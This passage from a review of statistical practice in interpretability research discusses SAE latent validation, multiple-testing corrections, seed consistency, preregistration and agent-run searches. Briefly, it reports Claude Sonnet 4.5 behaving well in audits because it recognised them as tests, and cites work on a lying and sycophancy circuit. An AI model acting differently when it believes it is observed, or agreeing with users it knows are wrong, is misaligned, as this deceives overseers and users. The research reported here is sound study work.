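If a latent adds nothing, it is interchangeable with its knockoff in the model, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are false. Because of the added 1, the method returns either at least ten latents or none when q = 0.1.

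A latent "adds nothing" in this sense if it is independent of the label given the values of all the other latents in the analysis. Such a latent can still be related to sentiment.

### 129 sentiment latents in Pythia-70M

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to SAE latents from one layer of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The layer has 32,768 latents, too many for this construction, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 of them, all with W of at least 0.158. By the formula in step 4, at most 11 latents had a W of −0.158 or lower.

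If the assumptions hold, this is much better evidence than a list of the latents that correlate most strongly with sentiment. Choosing 512 latents by activation doesn't bias the test, because the choice doesn't depend on the labels. But it limits the conclusion to 1.6% of the layer and probably excludes latents that respond to sentiment strongly but rarely.

The assumption about the distribution is more doubtful. Enkhbayar built the knockoffs as though the latents followed a joint normal distribution, but one of the selected latents is active on only 5.2% of the sentences. A normally distributed knockoff would be non-zero on practically all of them, and often negative. Matching the latents' averages and correlations may be enough for an approximate result, but the exact guarantee no longer applies. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a review by twelve statisticians,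 lists the effect of a wrong distribution as an open problem for knockoffs. Knockoffs are also partly random, and Enkhbayar used a single random seed, so it is unclear how many of the 129 latents another draw would select.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents examined carry information relevant to the task and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because the method can miss real but weak effects. It may also reject both of two latents that respond to the same favourable words, since neither adds much once the other is known. Of the 512 values of W, 332 were positive, so at most 180 were negative. Latents that add nothing should fall equally on both sides of zero, so probably at least 150 latents were informative, and some of them missed the threshold. Enkhbayar also describes the latents with the most negative values as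 misleading, but chance alone would produce some negative values.

Two of the supporting figures are circular, because the selected latents are by definition the ones with high W. Their average W was 5.4 times the average size of W among the rest, and the gap between the two averages was 1.79 standard deviations. Sorting normal noise and comparing the top quarter with the rest in the same way would give a ratio of about 2 and a larger gap, about 2.7 standard deviations.

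As Enkhbayar acknowledges, a latent can predict the labels even if the model doesn't use it. Probes have the same limitation. The knockoff method would probably select some latents even in an untrained Pythia, since a simple probe can predict sentiment from an untrained BERT.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, proved that evidence of association generally can't determine the effect of an intervention. On ordinary text, a model's activations vary only in certain directions, and an intervention can move them in others, where the text provides no evidence of how the output would change. In one example, they used a different test of importance with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to select 39 latents in Gemma-2-9B, then ablated two of them on the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the top-ranked latent hardly changed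 the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

Guo and colleagues chose that example after seeing the results, but their overall figures support it. Across four model-SAE pairs, gradients correctly predicted the direction of an ablation's effect in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for predictions based on association. The association-based figures are below 50% perhaps partly because that method uses only one token position and predicts no change if a latent is inactive there.

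### Heads that pass where nothing is decided

Corrections for multiple testing take the null hypothesis as given. If it is the wrong one for the researcher's claim, findings that have nothing to do with that claim will pass the correction.

*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) studied how Qwen3-14B assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. The model writes a code such as N18.9 one character at a time, and the first letter indicates a broad area of medicine. For each of the model's 1,600 attention heads, Saha Roy replaced the head's output with its average and measured how much this reduced the *margin*, the model's preference for the letter it wrote over the other possible letters.

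Saha Roy then ran the same procedure on *null events*, which were random positions in ordinary prose where the model was not choosing a code, with a random letter as the supposed choice at each. At a target false discovery rate of 5%, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure flagged 309 heads as having a positive effect and 282 as having a negative one.

These 591 results reflect real effects, so a stricter correction should not have removed them. The null hypothesis was that a head's average effect was exactly zero, and this was false for many heads. Some heads sharpen or flatten the model's probability distribution over letters wherever they act, which has no particular connection with diagnosis codes.

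Saha Roy's remedy was to subtract each head's average effect at null events from its average effect at real decisions and rank the heads by the difference. As a check, Saha Roy compared two halves of the null events in the same way and found no significant heads.

Subtracting a baseline is sensible, but this check doesn't show that random letters in prose are the right baseline for real decisions. It compares two halves of the same set of events, which should differ only by chance, so it shows only that the test is well calibrated for such comparisons. Suppose a head only strengthens whatever preference the model already has. At real decisions the model usually favours the letter it wrote (median margin +6.02), so the head raises the margin. At null events the random letter is usually far behind (median margin −4.95), so the head lowers the margin. Subtracting this negative effect makes the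 head look even more important to the decision. A better baseline might use words that the model wrote at places where it was not choosing a code.

After the subtraction, 429 heads still had a significant positive effect on the choice of the first letter and 546 had a significant negative one, together 61% of all heads. With 100 discharge summaries, even a very small effect is significant if it is consistent. Saha Roy therefore relied on effect sizes and on further interventions, which gave far stronger evidence than the number of significant heads. Ablating the eight highest-ranked heads removed 62% of the margin on the median summary. Copying their outputs into another patient's summary restored 67% of the original choice. Eight random heads did almost nothing in either test.

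An earlier version of the method failed more completely. It scored a head by how closely its output pointed in a fixed direction, which Saha Roy had computed from the correct codes. When no head has a real effect, every finding is false, so a procedure that limits the average false share to 10% should return findings in at most 10% of trials. This one returned findings in all 800 trials. Each head's output tends to point slightly towards or away from any given direction at nearly every position, so the test counted the same quirk as new evidence each time. Saha Roy reports this failure and abandoned the method.

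Geneformer is a model trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells, and biologists hope that its attention between genes shows which genes regulate which. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) used attention to predict which genes would change after an experimenter suppressed another gene. The AUROC was 0.70, well above chance. But ranking genes by how much their activity varies between cells gave 0.88, without any information about which gene had been suppressed. Adding attention to a few simple facts about each gene did not improve the predictions. Kendiukhov applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to 153 tests, but found this problem by comparing attention with simple gene statistics.

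### What survived in other corrected searches

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, looked for latents that could explain why GPT-2 small sometimes gives the wrong name in indirect object identification. The model failed on 61 of their 300 prompts. They tested all 24,576 latents in one layer for a difference between failures and successes. To correct for multiple comparisons, they chose Holm's method, a slightly less strict version of Bonferroni, over Benjamini-Hochberg because they planned to interpret each significant latent by hand. After correction, 146 latents were significant.

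The strongest of these latents was about 56 times more active on failures than on successes, and its label in the Neuronpedia catalogue referred to cryptographic keys. It was responding to the word "keys". In 45 prompts, one person gave another "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of them, compared with 19 of the other 255. Ablating the latent reduced the number of correct answers on those 45 prompts from three to two.

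When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed those 45 prompts, only five latents passed, partly because the test lost statistical power with only 19 failures remaining. They also generated four new sets of prompts. The model still failed on most of the prompts about keys, but a different latent came first every time. Some change in the top latent is unsurprising, because the ten strongest latents in the original set had nearly equal effects.

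The 146 latents probably do differ between failures and successes, so they were not false positives in the statistical sense. But many of them seem to reflect a single fact about one word, which makes the number of significant latents a poor measure of how much such a search has found.

Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, searched 2,304 neurons in TabPFN, a model for tabular data, for neurons that respond to a single category of medical diagnosis. After a Bonferroni correction over every neuron-category pair, the best pair was significant in two of four hospital prediction tasks. But one of the two measures in their test could never be significant after this correction. Its p-value is based on a neuron's rank among the 2,304, so it can't be lower than 1/2,304, and the correction multiplies it by more than twice the number of neurons. The significant results depend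 on the other measure, which captures how exclusively a neuron responds to one category. Its p-value assumes that a neuron's scores for different categories are independent, and Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that related diagnoses can violate this assumption.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to 18 results from three kinds of intervention on six models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The interventions targeted a circuit that the paper links to both lying and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when the users are wrong. After the correction, 14 results remained significant. Two of the other four came from a model whose rate of the behaviour was already at its maximum. A correction over 18 tests is easy to pass when the effects are large, and it doesn't account for any earlier search for the circuit.

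Maleki and colleagues propose that statisticians develop multiple-testing methods for validating circuits when researchers screen thousands of neurons. They also suggest a measure like R² for how much of a model's behaviour a circuit accounts for, but they don't give a procedure for either. The effect of an edge in a circuit depends on which other edges are present, a difficulty that mostly doesn't arise with single genes or latents. In the network with two sufficient pathways, cutting either one alone makes no difference, but cutting both destroys the output. Statisticians would have to define what makes a single edge a false discovery before they could control the false discovery rate.

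## Confirming a finding on fresh material

A correction for multiple testing uses the data from the search and covers only the candidates and choices that the researcher counted. She can also test her finding again on material that played no part in the search. If the finding holds up there, the number of candidates she tried and whether she kept a record of them matter much less. What she can conclude depends on how the new material differs from the material she searched.

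| What is new | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the same source | The network and the kind of text | Did the result depend on those particular prompts? |
| A dataset from elsewhere | The network | Does it hold for other kinds of text? |
| An SAE or probe trained again | The network and its activations | Did the tool's random starting point produce it? |
| A network trained again | The architecture and training data | Did it depend on one training run? |
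| Another model family | At most the task | Is it true of language models or only of this one? |
| A different intervention | The network and the prompts | Does the causal claim survive another way of testing it? |

Testing a finding on new prompts is the easiest check, but it establishes the least. It can rule out luck with the first set of prompts, as it did for Shilov and colleagues' neuron communities, but it can't rule out a quirk of the one model studied.

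A new dataset can change what a component seems to do. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) rechecked an attention head in Pythia-160m that earlier work had labelled a "previous-token head". On 150 texts from a large general collection, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. That is probably well above chance, so the label has some basis, but it describes less than half of what the head does on ordinary text.

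To confirm a finding in another network, the researcher also has to say what should recur, because head 6 in layer 2 of one model has no natural counterpart in another. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant over training and across model sizes while the heads that carried it out changed. They also use an example from neuroscience to show why a second intervention is useful. Silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts its song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to that region. The sudden silencing also disrupts other regions that depend on the silenced one. In networks, ablating a head can instead hide its importance, because later components can partly compensate for the loss.

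### How the best latent loses its score

Suppose a researcher again correlates 32,768 latents with sentiment over 300 reviews, but this time some latents really are related to it. Their true correlations vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the small sample adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.058. The measured correlations then have a standard deviation of just under 0.08, and the best will typically be about 0.32. If both distributions are normal, the expected true correlation of a latent is

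measured correlation × 0.05² / (0.05² + 0.058²) = 0.43 × measured correlation

The winning latent should therefore score only about 0.14 on new reviews, because it won partly on merit and partly by luck, and the luck doesn't carry over.

The lower score can still be convincing. She is now testing a single latent that she chose beforehand, so a correlation of 0.11 on 300 held-out reviews is enough for significance at the 0.05 level, and this latent would reach that about six times in ten. If she had searched 1,200 reviews instead of 300, the best latent would have scored lower in the search, at about 0.24, but higher on new reviews, at about 0.18.

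A held-out set gives a valid test only if it has no influence on the researcher's choices. Suppose she takes 100 latents that are unrelated to sentiment or to one another, and uses the held-out reviews only to learn whether each latent's correlation with sentiment is positive or negative. She flips the negative ones, scales all 100 equally and adds them up. By chance, each latent's correlation on the held-out reviews differs from zero by 0.046 on average, and after the flips all these chance correlations are positive. The sum therefore has a correlation of about 0.42 with sentiment on the held-out reviews, but zero, on average, on any others. The held-out set is no longer a valid test of the sum, even though she used it only to choose 100 signs and never fitted a model to it.

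A researcher who tries another layer each time the held-out score is disappointing gradually selects her result using the held-out data, though few people would do this on purpose. The usual protection is to set aside a final portion of the data and look at it only once. This is easy with prompts, because she can usually collect more. Models and tasks are scarcer, and so many teams have searched GPT-2 small on the name task that neither counts as fresh material any more.

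Training and test examples can also overlap by accident. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports such an overlap in Delphi, a software library for describing latents automatically. The team found it only when they rebuilt the library's sampling step.

### SAEs trained from different seeds

A researcher who finds a sentiment latent in one SAE might expect to find it in another SAE trained on the same activations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed for the starting weights. They then matched latents one-to-one between SAEs to maximize overall similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least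 0.7 each time.

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one MLP block of Pythia-160m and found that they shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents still appeared in none of the other eight.

The shared latents match too closely to be coincidences. Pythia-160m's activation vectors have 768 dimensions, and by the formula for the best of M candidates, the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given latent would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.16. But many of the unshared latents also looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description had a detection score of 0.865, although its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and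 Belrose chose such examples for their high scores, so the examples show that some unshared latents are readable, but not that most are. Latents that recurred in more SAEs had higher scores on average.

Overlap was lower in larger SAEs and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so a match between two of them is weaker confirmation than it appears.

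"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" concludes that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not the list of features the network uses. Two different sets of latents can then both be useful, much as postcodes and school districts can both be sensible ways to divide a city. This is a reasonable defence of SAEs as a tool for exploring. It doesn't help a researcher who wants to list every feature in a model and check that none is dangerous, since training with another seed would have given her a different list.

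Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, think it is too early to give up and want researchers to treat consistency between runs as a standard for SAEs. Their TopK SAEs reached 0.80 on language-model activations. That figure is an average cosine similarity between partners, so it can't be compared with the 42%. A pair with a similarity of 0.6 gets partial credit in the average but counts as a failure under the stricter rule.

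Song and colleagues also adapt a theorem under which two SAEs must learn the same directions if they reconstruct sparse data perfectly and the data are varied enough. For an SAE with n latents, of which k are active at a time, the theorem uses k × C(n, k)² data points, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from n. With 16,384 latents and 64 active, the number of data points has more than 360 digits. The theorem shows that agreement is possible in principle but doesn't guarantee it in any SAE that people train.

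The two teams also disagree about SAE design. In artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions, Song and colleagues found that TopK recovered the true directions far better than a standard SAE, 0.97 against 0.63. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs on GPT-2 were less consistent with each other than standard ones. In the artificial test, Song and colleagues gave TopK the correct number of latents and the correct number of active ones, which nobody knows for a language model.

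Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared across runs. The average was about 75% under a more lenient rule that compared only decoder directions. Most latents recurred in either nearly every run or almost none. The unstable ones fired less often and tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones.

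As a group, however, the unstable latents occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they weren't pure noise. Each SAE divided that region differently, which looks like non-identifiability within a limited part of the space. A researcher can therefore train several SAEs and base her claims on the latents that recur.

She can't tell from the usual scores whether she has trained an SAE long enough for this. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens came close to the reference on reconstruction and on finding labelled concepts, but only 2% of its latents strictly matched latents in the reference. With 50 million tokens, the share was 29%.

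Recurrence also can't replace a null model. Different SAEs trained on a network with random weights might well share many of the single-token latents that Heap and colleagues found in such a network.

### Writing the plan down first

Fresh material provides a fair test only if the researcher decides beforehand what would count as a failure. In *preregistration*, she writes down her hypotheses, data, exclusions, statistical test and threshold before she sees the results, and files the plan where she can't alter it. In a *registered report*, a journal also reviews the plan before the study and agrees to publish the results whatever they are, so she doesn't need a significant result to get published.

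Other fields offer some evidence that this helps. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) reviewed large American trials of heart disease treatments. Of the 30 published before 2000, when registration became a requirement, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. In psychology, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that 44% of registered reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Neither comparison was an experiment, so other differences may have contributed. Heart disease treatments may have become harder to improve on, and psychologists may save registered reports for ideas they doubt. Still, gaps this large are hard to explain without many false positives in the unregistered work.

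Interpretability researchers have started to preregister, mostly informally. Mahale fixed his grid of circuit analyses in advance. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* set decision rules for two groups of follow-up experiments, added the outcomes without editing the rules, and listed the analyses it had not planned, including the one that exposed the overlap in Delphi. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which compares representations across models, reports the outcome of every preregistered prediction, including the failures. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) set numerical thresholds before analysing circuits in small transformers. It credits three of its most useful results to this practice, which prevented claims that missed their thresholds from being quietly weakened.

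The value of an analysis plan written in advance depends on who can vouch for its date. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of how models respond to stated scoring rules, fixed its plan with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, but acknowledges that this record is self-attested. The only outside timestamp shows that the plan existed before grading, but some model outputs already existed by then. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a study of language-model reasoning, used a public registry. Its registration listed four hypotheses, an exact test and a Bonferroni correction for 15 comparisons, and disclosed that the team had already seen one model's accuracy on two benchmarks.

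That study's computing cost less than five dollars, which points to a weakness of preregistration in this field. Anyone can run an open model and register the plan a few hours later, whereas a medical team can't secretly run a trial before registering it. A plan is more persuasive when the material to be tested doesn't exist yet, such as a model that nobody has released or an SAE that nobody has trained.

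### When AI agents run the search

Researchers increasingly give the search to AI agents, which propose hypotheses about a component, test them and revise them. An agent can try far more hypotheses than a person, and its final report may mention only one. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), an agent designs a causal experiment to test its current hypothesis and generates new ones if the hypothesis fails. If each wrong hypothesis has a 5% chance of passing, a loop like this will accept one after 20 attempts on average, unless it finds a correct one first.

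Haklay and colleagues examined how to judge agents that explain model components. They asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, to work out what each attention head or MLP block does in six published circuits, from models ranging from GPT-2 small to LLaMA-7B. The agent used attention patterns, activation patching and the *logit lens*, which shows what the model would predict if a given layer were its last. It listed three to five hypotheses per round and averaged 4.5 rounds per component, so a typical component had about 14 to 22 hypotheses, some of them presumably repeats. It made 6,382 tool calls in total. Claude then grouped components with similar roles, and GPT-5 judged whether the explanations matched the published ones.

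The agent came fairly close to the human experts, but so did a simpler system in which Claude read a fixed set of results and answered once. Letting the agent design experiments therefore did not consistently improve the scores.

The scores may also have partly reflected memory. When the team asked Claude about the name circuit without giving it any data, it listed the heads and their roles. To test how much this mattered, the team mixed the real experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy dropped sharply once the shuffled part exceeded 70%, so the agent was using the data. Below that level accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because the agent could still find the pattern despite the noise or because it remembered the answer. Newer models are more capable, but their training data also includes more of the literature.

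Haklay and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't require a published answer to compare against. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should change the model's output very little. They scored each grouping of heads from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them.

| Task and model | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run |
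|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Names, Pythia-160m | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 small | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects, GPT-2 medium | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Tracking objects, LLaMA-7B | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent beat random grouping on every task, and its best run beat the human experts on three of the five. The comparison with the experts is another case of the best-of-many problem. On the acronym task, the agent's scores had a standard deviation of 0.17 across runs. The best of 15 independent runs with that spread would score about 0.28, close to the 0.30 that the agent's best run achieved. Haklay and colleagues suggest using the score to choose among runs, which is sensible as long as somebody then scores the chosen run on new examples.

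Gelman and Loken's forking paths are hard to correct for in human research because nobody can rerun a researcher's month of exploration on different data. With an agent, a team can repeat the entire search on a network with random weights, as many times as its compute allows, and compare the best explanations with those from the trained network. An agent that merely recited a published circuit would probably recite it for the random network too. The team would need to keep the logs of every run, including the runs it discarded.

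### How much confirmation is enough

Researchers disagree about how much confirmation a finding needs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes the strictest standard. Every confirmatory paper would have to state what it is explaining, how badly the best explanation still fits, whether other explanations fit equally well, how much the result changes with seeds, data and analysis choices, which null models it beats, and how far the claim extends. The best argument for this standard is that researchers already adopted some of its remedies, such as random baselines and limits on probes, after separate scandals. A common standard would save them from discovering each problem separately. Researchers could still choose a question that favours their explanation, but readers would be able to see that choice.

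Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), defend a freer way of working. Statistical tests are good at deciding between a few known hypotheses, but Olah and Jermyn think interpretability researchers don't yet know which hypotheses to consider. A physicist in the 1800s could have tested every available theory of why the Sun shines and missed nuclear fusion. They call carefully measuring a badly chosen metric a kind of "Cargo-Cult Science". As an example from their own work, they describe a change to SAE training that looked promising by its summary statistics until they inspected the features.

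In place of statistical significance, Olah and Jermyn propose the *signal of structure*, a pattern so intricate that neither noise nor the instrument could have produced it. Robert Hooke's drawing of cells would be convincing even if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens first. Such a pattern answers the charge of cherry-picking, and the weights between curve detectors may well be one. But few findings are that striking, and they concede that it is very easy to fool oneself. They also note that structure in a saliency map can come from the image. A null model rules out such sources, so their standard needs one whenever the source of a pattern is in doubt.

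*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, proposes testing an insight by whether it helps with a concrete task. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress by reconstruction and sparsity, but felt it had learned little about whether SAEs were worth the effort. It learned more from tasks. For instance, it had predicted that probes built on SAE latents would cope better with unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false. The team still allows for curiosity, but suggests limiting it to about two weeks before looking for a task that could confirm the insight.

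Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped misbehaving in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests. During an audit, researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, and the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better. The change in behaviour was clearer evidence that the work was useful than any interpretability score could have been.

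*Dead Salmons* replies that a test of usefulness can also produce spurious findings if it lacks a null model or a measure of uncertainty. If a random direction of the same length also made Sonnet 4.5 misbehave 7% of the time, the 8% would be weak evidence about the role of recognising tests. The editing benchmark described earlier had this fault, since an SAE that reconstructed nothing scored almost as well on it as a fully trained one. Google DeepMind's team recognises part of the problem, and it recommends trying simple methods first, warns against overfitting to a task, and says that side effects of an intervention are hard to rule out. Comparing a method with simpler ones shows which works best, but a researcher who also claims to explain why it works needs to compare it with a random direction too.

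Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who helped develop distributed alignment search, rejects the idea that interpretability is in a special crisis. He thinks its researchers worry about their methods more than people in any other area of AI, and that the other areas should worry more. When reports suggested that some celebrated gains from later stages of model training came from contaminated data, the researchers involved carried on and made progress. He has a point that a field that publishes its failures will look worse than one that doesn't, but this doesn't make any particular finding more likely to be true.

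Potts takes the danger of spurious structure seriously, especially when researchers try an intervention at every location in a model. He prefers to guard against it by requiring that a learned direction work on new cases. In his experience, directions found in random networks fail this test. He accepts that very flexible non-linear methods might still pass it, and that a researcher who trains on every relevant example has no new cases to test on.
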